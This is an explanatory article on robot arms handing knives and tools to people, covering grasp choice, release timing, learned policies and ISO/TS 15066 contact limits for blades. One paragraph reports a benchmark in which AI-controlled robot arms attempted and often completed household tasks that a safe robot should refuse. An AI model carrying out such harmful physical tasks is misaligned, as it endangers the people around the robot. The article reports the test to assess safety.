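# Handing tools from robots to people safely, and why capable robots are still kept apart

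## What a handover involves, and how learned robots work

A robot-to-human handover is the transfer of an object from a robot's gripper to a person's hand, from the approach to the release. Many jobs that people want robot assistants to do end in a handover, such as passing an instrument to a surgeon, a drink to a guest or a tool to a worker whose other hand is busy. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes a handover as a joint action, in which giver and receiver each predict what the other will do and adjust to it. The review divides the action into two phases, separated by the receiver's first touch of the object. In the first phase, the two communicate, the giver grasps the object and both reach out. Both then hold the object until the giver lets go.

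One of the review's examples is a mechanic under a car who asks for a tool. Suppose the tool is a utility knife with its blade out, and the giver is a robot arm beside the car. The mechanic holds out a hand but cannot see the arm well and has little room to move away from it.

### From the request to the withdrawal

The arm has to choose the right object, and a spoken request may fit several. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Chen, Avula and colleagues, 2025) combines speech with gaze. The user looks at a picture of the objects on a monitor, and software estimates from a face camera which one the user is looking at. A mechanic under a car has no monitor to look at, so the arm may bring the wrong object. If two knives lie on the bench, one with its blade retracted, the mechanic may expect that one and carelessly grab the open one.

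The robot then grasps the tool, and its grasp determines which part is left for the person to hold. Ortenzi and colleagues observe that someone driving a screw holds the screwdriver by its handle, but someone passing it on should hold the metal rod. Likewise, the robot should grip the knife by the blade end. One of the comparison systems in the user study *Intent-Handover* (2025) picked any grasp that would hold. A robot that does this may well take the handle, leaving the mechanic only the blade to grab.

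The receiver's hand moves during the approach. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, used 1,000 recorded handovers between people to train an arm that adjusts to this movement. In their user studies, it finished sooner than an arm that treated the receiver as stationary, and people found it more comfortable. But because the arm adjusts as it moves, nobody can check its path in advance, and the mechanic's other arm may come up into that path and hit the blade.

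The arm then presents the knife within reach and the right way round. *Safe robot affordance-based grasping and handover for Human-Robot assistive applications* (Blengini, Cen Cheng and Indri, 2024) describes a mobile arm that carries a tool upright, with the handle up and the dangerous part towards the floor, and stops at a safety distance from the hand. This orientation suits a standing receiver, but if the receiver is a mechanic lying on the floor beneath the tool, the blade may point at the mechanic's forearm.

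Once the mechanic touches the handle, the robot and the mechanic share the load. Ortenzi and colleagues report that when one person hands an object to another, the giver loosens their grip as the receiver takes the weight, keeping grip force roughly proportional to the load the giver still carries. The giver guards against a drop while the receiver sets the pace. If a robot's gripper stays fully closed, the mechanic pulls harder, and the knife jerks free when the gripper gives way.

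Handovers between people last about 500 milliseconds on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), so a robot that matches them has a fraction of a second to open its gripper. Robots usually let go when the person pulls hard enough. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the gripper opened when the person pulled with at least 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object, or automatically after ten seconds without a sufficient pull. The objects in that study were meant for a shelf, but if a robot were holding an open knife above someone's arm, releasing it after ten seconds would drop the blade on the arm.

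The arm still has to withdraw. If a gripper finger catches on the knife as the arm pulls back, it can tug the knife out of a person's loose grip.

Much can go wrong in the release alone, as *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) shows. In its experiment, twelve blindfolded people took rigid objects from a robot arm. The blindfolds were partly meant to imitate the conditions of mechanics working under a vehicle. Under one simple rule, the gripper opened when the force between person and object exceeded 1 newton. This succeeded in 67.5% of handovers, but the gripper often let go at the first touch. Under another rule, the gripper opened when the arm's share of the load fell below 20% of the object's weight, with a separate threshold for light objects. This succeeded in 65.0% of handovers, but the gripper released light objects too early and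 held on to heavy ones until some participants gave up.

Both rules depend on an ambiguous force signal. A hand that brushes the object from below pushes it up, and so does a hand that has grasped it and lifts. Li and colleagues had the arm make small vertical probing movements and measure the force that came back. They modelled that force as f = w·u, where u is the intended vertical velocity and w is a slope that can differ between upward and downward motion. A firm grip resists movement in both directions, whereas a hand resting underneath resists only the downward push. The gripper opened only if the fitted model showed, at 99% confidence, that the person could carry half the object's weight and exert 0.5 newtons in either direction.

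This method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, failing in three of 120 attempts (ten objects per person). The result is strong evidence that probing works better than waiting for a pull. But three experts judged success from video by whether the person had a firm grip at the moment of release, so a firm grip on a knife's blade would also count. The experimenters had also placed each object in the gripper in a predefined orientation.

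### How a learned robot produces its movements

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next movements. An engineer can assemble a policy from separate parts. In the system of Blengini and colleagues, one neural network marks the dangerous part, the handle and the best place to grip, another tracks the hand, and written constraints keep the tool upright along its path. Because the constraints are written out, anyone can find the one that makes the blade point down.

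A vision-language-action model, or VLA, puts most of this into one trained network. It takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, add a component that outputs movements, and train the whole network on recordings of robots at work. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this last step to a task close to the mechanic's, in which an arm handed bolts and screwdrivers to a person assembling a small chair. The policy received the gripper's position and pictures from a scene camera and a wrist camera, and it output a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Each chunk held 16 movements at ten per second, or 1.6 seconds of motion. The robot executed the first eight, then took new pictures and computed a new chunk. During those 0.8 seconds, it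 followed a plan based on the old pictures, even if the hand had moved.

The person need not say which tool comes next. Xu and colleagues write the policy as a probability distribution over movements a, given observations o and an instruction l. What the person wants, z, is hidden, so the policy in effect averages over the possibilities:

π(a | o, l) = ∫ π(a | o, l, z) p(z | o, l) dz

Here p(z | o, l) is the probability of each intention given what the cameras show. For example, "wants the screwdriver now" is likely if the person's hand is outstretched, and "not yet" is likely if it is still busy with a bolt. The network has to learn the connection from examples. Nobody programs the two factors, and the network does not compute them separately.

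The examples are demonstrations, of which Xu and colleagues used 100. One person sat at the table and built the chair while another steered the arm with a hand controller, and the computer recorded images and movements together. Training adjusts the network until it responds to a recorded image with movements like those that followed in the recording. A knife-handling policy trained this way would keep the blade turned away from people because its demonstrators did, without any written rule. It would also produce another chunk for any image it received, even if the scene were unfamiliar.

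A VLA with earlier training on general manipulation attempted the chair task ten times with a person who had not taken part in the training recordings. In these ten rollouts (complete attempts at the task), it completed every step and made one mistake, from which it recovered. A network trained on the chair task alone completed half the steps on average. There were no collisions during handovers. Ten rollouts at a table with screwdrivers are too few to judge the risk of rare accidents, but they show that a VLA can learn the sequence of a handover from examples.

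They also showed that the robot sometimes handed over an object before the person had put out a hand. Xu and colleagues traced this to the chunks. A training image from half a second before the hand appears shows someone who is not ready, yet the chunk recorded with it already contains the start of the handover. The network therefore learns that such an image can precede a movement towards the person. In use, the arm starts forward too early, reaches positions that the demonstrations never covered, and then completes the handover. Executing less of each chunk makes this rarer but cannot rule it out, and can make the motion less smooth. The researchers instead steered the policy's output while it ran. In a study with 16 participants, this gave faster work and fewer failures than a policy with shorter execution. A false start with a screwdriver is mostly a nuisance, but with an open knife it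 puts the blade near a person who is not looking for it.

### What robots can do in 2026, and what a handover still asks of them

Manipulation robots have become much more capable. VLAs can generalise to unfamiliar settings and carry out long tasks, as Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026). A newer approach, described in *JustRUA* (2026), controls the robot with a general-purpose model that has had no robot training. Most of these studies use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested it on five established manipulation benchmarks, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that it beat existing methods by substantial margins, though it did worse when it had to command joint angles instead of gripper positions. In a pilot with a two-armed robot, *VICTR* (2026) found Astra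 a capable planner that submitted chunks of one to three seconds, but judged robot-specific policies still better at physical execution. In September 2026 the benchmarking company Robocurve tested models on real arms, giving them five household tasks that a safe robot should refuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a model from the research institute Ai2, completed 6 of 71. None of those tasks was a handover, but even Astra failed more than a third of its attempts, which makes it poorly suited to carrying an open blade to someone.

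Whether such a robot could ever do so depends partly on how it handles situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which its model was trained. An example is a gloved hand reaching out from under a car when the training data showed only people seated at a table. Calibration also matters. It is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Of 100 knife handovers that a perfectly calibrated model rates 80% likely to succeed, about 80 do, so the model may still fail at the other 20. Functional safety, the third factor, is the engineering discipline of showing that a protective function works with a stated reliability, even when parts fail. For example, an arm meant to stop when a hand comes near the blade must also stop when the camera that detects the hand loses power.

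Industry has mostly protected people from robots by keeping the two apart. Traditionally, barriers enclose the robot in a work cell, though some newer installations use a monitored distance instead. Both methods work by preventing contact, but a handover requires it. While the mechanic and the robot share the load, both are holding the knife, with hand and gripper a few centimetres apart. A safeguard that stopped the arm whenever a person came within reach would therefore stop every handover before it was complete.

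As a partial solution, the robot can put the knife down on a surface and retreat, which Ortenzi and colleagues call an indirect handover. The receiver then chooses when and how to pick it up. This is probably the better arrangement for a mechanic standing at a bench. But the receiver has to move more, and the mechanic under the car has little room to do so.

Handing the knife directly to a person leaves three problems to solve. First, the robot has to keep the edge away from skin while both of them hold the knife, and let go at the right moment. Second, the robot's policy must act less confidently in scenes unlike those it was trained on. Third, because the policy will sometimes fail anyway, something, perhaps a separate program that monitors it, has to predict the failure while the blade is still far enough from the hand for the arm to stop.

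## Handing over a knife: grasp, presentation and release

To keep the edge away from skin, the robot must first choose where to hold the knife. In their review, Ortenzi and colleagues found more experiments on the phase before the physical handover, when the robot makes this choice, than on the handover itself, which includes the release.

### Choosing where to hold the tool

*Safe Robot Handover Using YOLO and Voice Commands or Visual Triggers* (Abdelkader, Mohammad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Michigan Technological University that divides each tool into three zones: a "safe" zone for the person to grasp, a "pick" zone for the robot to grasp, and a "sharp" zone that can injure. A neural network finds these zones and the person's hand in images from a depth camera. When the person requests a tool by voice or with a visual trigger, the arm grips the pick zone and offers the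 safe zone, with the sharp zone facing away from the person.

This rule is easy to understand and check, but a knife has little room for three zones. If the robot grips the handle, it has to share it with the person, which puts the gripper right next to the person's hand. If it grips the blade, the pick zone lies inside the sharp zone. Turning the sharp zone away from the person can also be difficult, because an arm generally needs six joints to hold an object at any angle anywhere within its reach, and this one has five.

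The researchers tested the system on handovers of knives and screwdrivers. Their abstract calls its operation safe and reliable, but doesn't define "safe" or give the number of trials or the success rate. The work therefore shows that zones can guide an arm, but not how often the arm gets them wrong.

Fixed zones also ignore what the person wants to do with the tool. A task-oriented handover presents an object so that the receiver can use it immediately, without shifting their grip. Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Handover*, built a system for this at ETH Zurich. It starts from a colour and depth image of one object on a clear table and a sentence naming the tool and its intended use. A large language model describes how the person will do the task, lists the object's relevant parts and names the part the person will hold. Later steps use only the list and the named part,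 but the researchers ask for the description because the model performs better when it has to write one.

The robot then has to find those parts in the image. A ready-made segmentation network, VLPart, proposes an outline for each part, and the language model checks the outlines for contradictions. For example, a mug's rim may overlap its body, but a pan's handle should not overlap its cooking surface. If a part is missing, the software removes every labeled point and groups the rest. The language model assigns these groups to parts when simple geometry cannot. This checking raised the share of parts found from 90% to 97% in pictures of knives, and from 60% to 73% in pictures of screwdrivers, whose shaft and tip look alike.

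Another program generates grips that would hold the object and keeps a few that lie well apart. The language model receives these grips, the positions and dimensions of the parts, and the name of the part the person will hold. It returns the number of the best grip.

Tulbure and colleagues tested this last choice separately, using 60 household objects from 12 classes, including knives. They counted a grip as good if it did not interfere with the grasp the person needed for the task. When people labelled the parts by hand and supplied the correct holding regions, 98% of 240 chosen grips were good. When the system had to identify the parts and holding regions itself, 79% were good. A simple rule that ranked grips by how well they avoided the person's part reached 74% with the same inputs. The language model therefore chooses well among grips if it has the right information, and most of the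 errors arise in earlier steps.

LLM-Handover, however, has no category for danger. It uses the task to decide which part to leave for the person, and the robot holds another. This works for cutting, because people hold a knife by its handle to cut. But one test task was to use a screwdriver as a hammer, for which the robot should hold the handle and leave the shaft to the person. By the same logic, if someone wanted a knife to crack a nut with its handle, the robot would offer them the blade. The language model might avoid this, but the researchers did not test such a request. The Michigan Tech system treats the sharp zone as sharp whatever the task, which is a cruder rule but probably a better one for a knife.

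### Presenting the tool to a hand

After picking up an object, LLM-Handover carries it to a fixed area and turns it so that the part meant for the person points towards them. Tulbure and colleagues tested this with a robot arm in 75 handovers, five for each of the 12 object classes in ordinary use and 15 for unusual tasks such as opening a jar with a spoon. They report a success rate of 83%, but their rates for the separate groups of tasks work out at 60 of 75, or 80%. The success rate was highest, at 93%, for objects with clearly distinct parts, including the knife. The failures came from wrong part outlines, wrong reasoning about the task, too few usable grips and, slightly more often, problems planning the arm's motion.

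The researchers also asked 14 people to compare the system with GraspGPT, an earlier method that chooses grips for a task but was not designed around the receiver. Each participant was handed a bottle, a mug, a spoon, a pan, a hammer and, for two separate tasks, a screwdriver, and used each object on a mock-up board. Twelve of the 14 preferred LLM-Handover overall. Participants had to shift their grip after 14% of its handovers, compared with 36% for GraspGPT, and never when using the screwdriver on a screw. These results suggest that choosing a grip with the receiver's task in mind saves people effort. But no participant received a knife, and several said the robot ignored their hand when they reached for the object.

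A fixed handover point would not suit the mechanic under the car, who cannot move to it. *Intent-Handover* calculates the point from the receiver's body instead. A camera finds the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and the robot aims for a distance at which the elbow would bend to about 90 degrees. If the upper arm has length u and the forearm length f, this distance is

r = √(u² + f²)

For example, an upper arm of 30 cm and a forearm of 25 cm give a distance of about 39 cm forward from a point in the torso. The formula assumes that the person is sitting at a desk. If the person is a mechanic lying down with one arm free, a robot using the same formula could put the knife against the underside of the car.

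The system also tries to keep the gripper away from the receiving hand. After excluding grips on the part that the person needs, it picks the grip with the lowest value of

A = cos θ − d

where θ is the angle between the gripper's approach direction and the direction of the predicted hand, and d is the distance between gripper and hand. The value is lowest when the two approach from opposite sides and stay far apart. Nothing in the formula refers to the edge of a blade. The system succeeded in 110 of 150 trials with 30 participants, where success meant that it identified the right object and part and delivered the object to the person's hand. In 18 of the failures it had misunderstood the request, mostly because several objects on the table suited it. The other 22 came mainly from grips that left the arm without a feasible path.

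People also hold the same tool in different ways. They may grip a hammer near the end for force or closer to the head for precision. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) presented GENESIS-Handover, which uses generated pictures to represent these differences. GENESIS-Handover comes from the same Zurich laboratory as LLM-Handover.

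A language model writes several descriptions of how a right hand might hold the object for the task. For each description, an image model produces a picture of a hand holding that object. Other software reconstructs the hand and the object in three dimensions, using the hand to work out the scale. It then turns and shifts a model of the real object until it fits the object in the picture. This produces a set of possible grips, each specifying where the object should sit relative to the hand.

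When the handover begins, the robot's camera looks at the person's actual hand, and the software compares its joints with those of each generated hand:

D(i) = Σₖ ‖Jₖ(live) − Jₖ(i)‖²

Here J is the position of joint k relative to the wrist, and i numbers the generated grips. The robot selects the grip with the smallest D and keeps it until the end. As the person's hand moves, the robot recalculates its gripper's target to keep the object in the chosen position relative to the hand.

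Scheidemann and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The robot handed each of 12 participants a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush, once using GENESIS-Handover and once using the laboratory's previous system, for 60 handovers per system. A rater who did not know which system was in use judged from video how much each person had to adjust. With the new system, 16 handovers needed no adjustment, compared with 6 for the old one, and 11 needed a large adjustment, compared with 21. There were three failures with the new system and five with the old, such as drops or objects that people had to regrip with both hands, too few to show a difference between the systems. Ten of the 12 participants thought that the new system understood the task better. Eight preferred it overall, but a majority of that size could easily arise by chance.

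The robot never handed over a knife, which appears only in an offline comparison with recorded human grips. A typical generated grip was about 9 mm from the nearest human one, so the pictures represent quite well the ways people hold a knife.

### Whether anyone measured the danger

None of these studies measured the risk of injury. Michigan Tech's arm handed over knives, but the abstract does not describe the blades. LLM-Handover's trials included five knife handovers, but Tulbure and colleagues do not report whether the knife was sharp. Even five perfect handovers would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 45%. The *Intent-Handover* study also included a knife among its 16 objects. If participants asked for the objects about equally often, the complete system handed over the knife about nine times.

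Participants in that study rated how safe the complete system felt at 6.1 on a seven-point scale. The rating fell to 4.7 when the researchers switched off the rule that kept the gripper clear of the hand, and to 3.9 when they also stopped the system from leaving free the part that the person needed. The differences are large, but the questionnaire asked how safe people felt about contact between hand and gripper. A person who does not notice a knife's edge passing a centimetre from their wrist may still feel safe.

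Geometric tests do not measure the danger either. In *Leveraging Semantic and Geometric Information for Zero-Shot Robot-to-Human Handover*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) laid a numbered grid over a picture of each object and had a vision-language model name the squares that a person and a robot should grasp. To score a grip, they drew a plane through it, perpendicular to the gripper's direction of approach, and sampled 100 points from the person's part of the object. The grip succeeded if more than 80 of these points lay on the correct side of the plane. This reasonably tests whether the gripper leaves room for a hand, but it treats an error with a knife the same as one with a spoon.

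Pang, Xompero and colleagues came closer to measuring danger in *Towards safe human-to-robot handovers of unknown containers*. They used the distance between the gripper and a person's hand to estimate the probability of contact, but only in simulations of people passing cups to a robot. A similar experiment for knives could record the smallest distance between the edge and the skin, using a blunt replica with tracking markers to keep it harmless. Without such data, nobody can compare these handovers with a permitted contact force. The systems also don't check whether a particular person should receive a knife.

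The problem goes beyond these few systems. Ortenzi and colleagues found that success rate was the most common measure in handover research, and pointed out that it does not explain how or why errors occur. Most experiments they reviewed used a single class of object, usually a cylindrical one such as a bottle. Bottles are convenient for studying forces, but they have no part that a person must not touch.

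### Letting go

Until the release, the robot can keep the knife still by holding it tightly, but after the person takes hold, it has to loosen its grip without letting the knife fall. Grip force is how hard the fingers squeeze, and load force is roughly the part of the object's weight that the hand carries. Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, measured both while 18 people, working in pairs, passed weighted objects to each other. Ortenzi and colleagues note that in these measurements, grip force was no longer linearly related to load force when either person carried very little of the weight.

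This makes it harder to copy people. A robot can follow the straight line through the middle of the transfer, but the line is least reliable at the first touch and just before the end, when the robot has to decide whether to begin and whether to finish. *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers* (Chan, 2012) describes a controller, based on the measurements, that ran on the PR2, a two-armed research robot. People found its handovers more efficient and more intuitive than those of existing controllers. But *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* points out that controllers of this kind adjusted only the grip while the arm stood still. An arm that follows a moving hand also creates forces of its own, which the robot has to distinguish from the person's pull in its sensor readings.

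The following example is illustrative, with invented settings. A 300 g tool weighs about 2.94 newtons. Let L be the load that the robot still carries, and let it set its grip force to

G = 1 + 2L

in newtons, opening completely once the person carries 90% of the weight. Suppose that the friction between tool and fingers is such that a grip of 5 newtons can hold back a force of 5 newtons, and so on.

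| Share of weight the person carries | Load on the robot | Robot's grip force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 N | 6.9 N |
| Half | 1.47 N | 3.9 N |
| 80% | 0.59 N | 2.2 N |
| 90% | 0.29 N | 1.6 N, then opens |

At every stage the robot grips harder than it needs to for the weight it still carries. Until the person carries about two-thirds of the weight, the grip could also hold the whole tool if they suddenly let go. After that, the tool would slip if they let go, unless the robot tightened its grip in time.

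If the robot instead opened its gripper when the person carried only 20% of the weight, the remaining 2.35 newtons would have no support. Unless the person tightened their grip immediately, the tool would drop about 4 cm in the first tenth of a second, which is less time than most people need to react. People also tend to grab at a falling object, which is dangerous when the object is a knife.

A late release causes a different accident. If the gripper still resisted with 6.9 newtons after the person had taken the tool's whole weight, the person would have to pull that hard to free it. When the tool came loose, nothing would resist the pull, and a tool, hand and forearm weighing 1.8 kg together would jump about 4 cm in 0.15 seconds towards the person's body or other hand. Under the formula above, the gripper resists with only 1.6 newtons just before it opens, so the jerk is less than a quarter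 as strong.

The pull threshold for release in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* does not depend on the load. The robot held the object horizontally, and a sensor in its wrist measured the pull along the direction of the handover, which is a poor indication of how much weight the person has taken. Someone could trigger the release by tugging the handle with two fingertips while the robot still supported nearly all of the tool's weight.

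Human behaviour gives some support to a rule based on load. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023) found that the receiver's grip becomes stronger than the giver's before the load shifts between them. A receiver who has taken most of the weight will therefore usually have a firm grip already. The exceptions are receivers who lift from underneath without grasping, and Li and colleagues designed their probing movements to guard against these cases.

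People also use their eyes to time the release. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, found that givers begin to let go at the moment of contact, however fast the receiver's hand arrives, but release faster if it arrived faster, because they can see it coming. According to *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads*, givers who cannot see start to loosen their grip later, which prolongs the transfer, whereas wearing a glove makes no difference. The review found only four studies that had recorded grip forces, which is thin evidence on which to design a robot, but it suggests that a gripper relying on force alone will tend to release late and that a camera could help it prepare.

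A robot can also learn the timing from examples. *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* trained a network on forces and torques from handovers between people to recognise when a giver starts to let go. With the object used in training, the network commanded the release sooner. A knife held by its blade has a different balance and produces different torques, so the network would need new examples or at least new tests.

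### Errors that reach the hand

A mislabelled blade is probably the most dangerous error, because the robot can carry out every later step correctly and still cause harm. Tulbure and colleagues found that if the segmentation network mistakes a screwdriver's shaft for its handle, the language model cannot always detect this from the geometry and may end up with the two labels reversed. If the same happened with a knife, the robot would grip the handle and turn the blade towards the person. GENESIS-Handover can make a similar error when it fits the real object to the pictured one. Of 140 generated grips, 16 were unusable, mostly because the fit had failed, and phones, bottles and staplers sometimes came out turned by 180 degrees. The knife was not among these examples, perhaps because its two ends look different. Checking the tool again after pickup might catch some of these errors, but a check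 by the same network might well repeat the mistake.

The knife can also slip in the gripper. GENESIS-Handover assumes that the robot picked the object up exactly as planned and that it has not moved since. Scheidemann and colleagues report that this left some objects slightly misaligned but caused no failures with their mugs and tools. A knife gripped near the tip is harder, because its heavy handle can twist it between the gripper's fingers. If a 20 cm knife turned by 20 degrees, the end of its handle would move about 7 cm, but the robot would still aim as if the knife had not moved. Ortenzi and colleagues describe an optical sensor that detects a dropped object by its acceleration, but it could miss a knife that turns slowly.

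The person may move their hand late in the handover. LLM-Handover does not react to this, and GENESIS-Handover follows the hand but does not reconsider how the person wants to hold the object. In GENESIS-Handover's trials, people noticeably changed the shape of their hand in 27% of handovers, and two-thirds of these changes came shortly before the grasp. The robot's camera detected only half of the changes, mainly because something blocked its view of the hand during the final approach. Three-quarters of the participants were also unsure when the robot would let go, because it had no explicit rule for releasing and gave no signal. If a mechanic moved their fingers from the handle towards the blade just before the grasp, the robot might not see it, and a force sensor in its wrist would detect the change only once the fingers were touching the knife.

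## The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, applied to a blade

In some workplaces, a moving robot arm may touch people if its speed and force are kept low enough that a collision should cause no more than the beginning of pain. Engineers call this power and force limiting. ISO, the international standards organisation, set out the method in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). The specification also covers stopping the robot when a person is present, letting the person guide the arm by hand, and keeping the two a monitored distance apart. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that only power and force limiting accounts for physical contact, so it is the natural method to try for a handover.

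### Where the limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for each region of the body, and for clamping, where the robot traps a body part against something else, such as a wall, and brief impact, where the body part can recoil. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the limits for the back of the hand as 280 newtons for the first half-second of contact and 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, after that.

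Some of the limits come from experiments in which researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a measuring device against 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. The device had a small, angular plunger, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* therefore treats the resulting pressure limits as valid only when a "semi-sharp" part of a robot clamps someone. The limits for blunt contact have weaker support, because the drafters estimated them from earlier publications and considered them preliminary. For brief impacts, the specification at least doubles the clamping limits, since tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

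Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device and proposed new limits. The institute argues that nobody had verified the existing limits on human subjects. This criticism seems fair for the impact limits but too sweeping for the pressure limits from Mainz.

In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into Part 2 of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits went into Annex M unchanged. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the standard, marks Annex M as informative, meaning that it is non-binding guidance. So engineers still work with the 2016 values, including those the drafters considered preliminary.

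### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

An engineer needs to know how fast the arm may move, so the specification converts force into speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the soft tissue between them as a spring. When the robot hits a resting hand, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment, the compression and the force are at their greatest. The energy that has gone into the spring is

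½μv² = F²/2k

and solving for the speed gives

v = F/√(μk), with μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part at impact, F is the permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The effective masses m_H and m_R are the shares of the body's and the robot's mass that take part in the collision, and the reduced mass μ combines them. In the specification, m_R is half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the payload, which includes the gripper and whatever it holds, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) explains.

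Svarny and colleagues give the stiffness of the hand as 75,000 newtons per metre. Its effective mass in the specification is 0.6 kg, according to Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*. One of the arms that Svarny and colleagues tested, the KUKA iiwa, has about 20 kg of moving parts, so with an empty flange m_R is 10 kg. For a brief impact on a free hand, this gives

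μ = (1/0.6 + 1/10)⁻¹ = 0.566 kg

v = 280/√(0.566 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s

If the mechanic's hand is against the underside of the car, it cannot recoil. The calculation then treats m_H as infinite, so μ equals m_R, and the lower force limit applies because the arm may go on pressing:

v = 140/√(10 × 75,000) = 0.16 m/s

Svarny and colleagues calculated this speed for a clamped hand. It is about an eighth of the speed permitted for a free hand.

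The formula is often cautious for blunt contact. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions, many of them with padded arms, and in some cases the force stayed within the limits at up to four times the prescribed speed. But Zanella and colleagues warn that an arm's effective mass depends on its posture, and that in some postures it exceeds the specification's estimate, which makes the permitted speed too high.

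In this formula, a knife counts only as part of the payload. Adding a 1 kg gripper and a 300 g knife lowers the clamped speed from 0.16 to 0.15 m/s, and replacing the knife with a 300 g apple would give the same result.

### What an edge does to the calculation

Suppose the arm presses on the mechanic's palm with 10 newtons, a fourteenth of the clamping limit given above. If a flat surface spreads the force over 10 cm², the pressure is 1 N/cm². If the arm instead presses with 2 cm of an edge 0.1 mm wide, the area is 0.02 cm² and the pressure is 500 N/cm². A sharp knife has a narrower edge than that, and at 0.01 mm the pressure would be 5,000 N/cm². A check of force alone would pass all three contacts, because the force is 10 newtons each time.

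An engineer could check pressure instead by replacing F in the formula with p × A, where p is the permitted pressure and A is the contact area. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) does this for a brief impact on the chest, with a limit of 240 N/cm² and an area of 1 cm², and calculates a speed of 0.50 m/s. With the area of the 0.1 mm edge, the same calculation gives 0.01 m/s, at which the arm would need half a minute to cover the last 30 cm of its approach.

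Even that speed would have little evidence behind it. The standards' limits assume a contact area of at least 1 cm², as Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*. A draft ISO document on contact between people and machinery in general, *Safety of machinery*, sets a minimum area of 0.8 cm² for an evaluation, 40 times the area of the edge in the example.

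The model behind the formula also fails when skin is cut. It assumes that tissue stores energy and returns to its shape like a spring, but a blade parts the tissue. The model also uses pain as an early warning of injury, which works for squeezing because squeezing usually hurts well before it does damage. But people often notice a cut from a sharp blade only afterwards. A blade cuts more easily when it slides. If the edge rests on a finger with a force of 1 newton, the calculated pressure is 50 N/cm², well below the chest limit, yet a sharp knife drawn across the finger with that force may cut it.

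Experiments with edges much blunter than a knife's have produced cuts at speeds that the force formula permits. In their study of free hands, Kirschner and colleagues used one pendulum as the robot and another as the arm, with pig feet and claws in place of hands and fingers, and carried out 720 impacts with aluminium shapes. When the arm pendulum carried the heavier of two weights, a right-angled pointed corner cut the skin in 16.7% of impacts below 0.5 m/s. For the masses in that test, the formula with the 280-newton limit permits slightly more than 0.5 m/s. The other shapes caused no cuts at these speeds, and neither did the corner when the arm was lighter. The 16.7% rate is not an estimate of the risk to a person.

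### Why the knife counts as part of the application

The standards cover the held object, even though the force formula nearly leaves it out. ISO/TS 15066 requires the integrator, the company that sets the robot up for a particular job, to consider sharp edges on the gripper and the workpiece, and the possibility that the robot loses its hold on the workpiece. The integrator must also consider where the person is, and the specification gives the example of someone working under the robot, as the mechanic is.

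The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 avoids the term "collaborative robot" and allows only an application to be validated as collaborative. The application includes the arm, the workpieces and the task program, so passing every contact test with an empty gripper does not validate an arm for use with a knife. The introduction contrasts a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

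Roberta Nelson Shea, then head of technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, applied this reasoning to knives when she presented the specification at a conference. *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (Control Design, 2016) reports her view that a force-limited robot manipulating a knife is not an acceptable collaborative application and needs proper guarding. Her opinion carries weight because her employer sells force-limited arms. She was explaining the specification rather than quoting a ban from it, and she did not discuss a covered blade or a handle-first handover.

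ISO 10218-2 also excludes many of the places where people might want a robot to hand them tools. It applies to workplaces with restricted public access where the operators are working adults. It does not cover medical uses, consumer products or service robots that the public can approach. A garage open only to staff could fall within its scope, but an operating theatre or a private kitchen would not.

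### Whether precautions can make the handover safe enough

Someone who wants the robot to hand over knives can reply that it would offer the handle, move slowly and keep the edge covered. This fits the specification's order of priorities, in which the integrator first removes the hazard or substitutes something less dangerous, then adds protective measures such as speed limits, and only then relies on training, signs and gloves.

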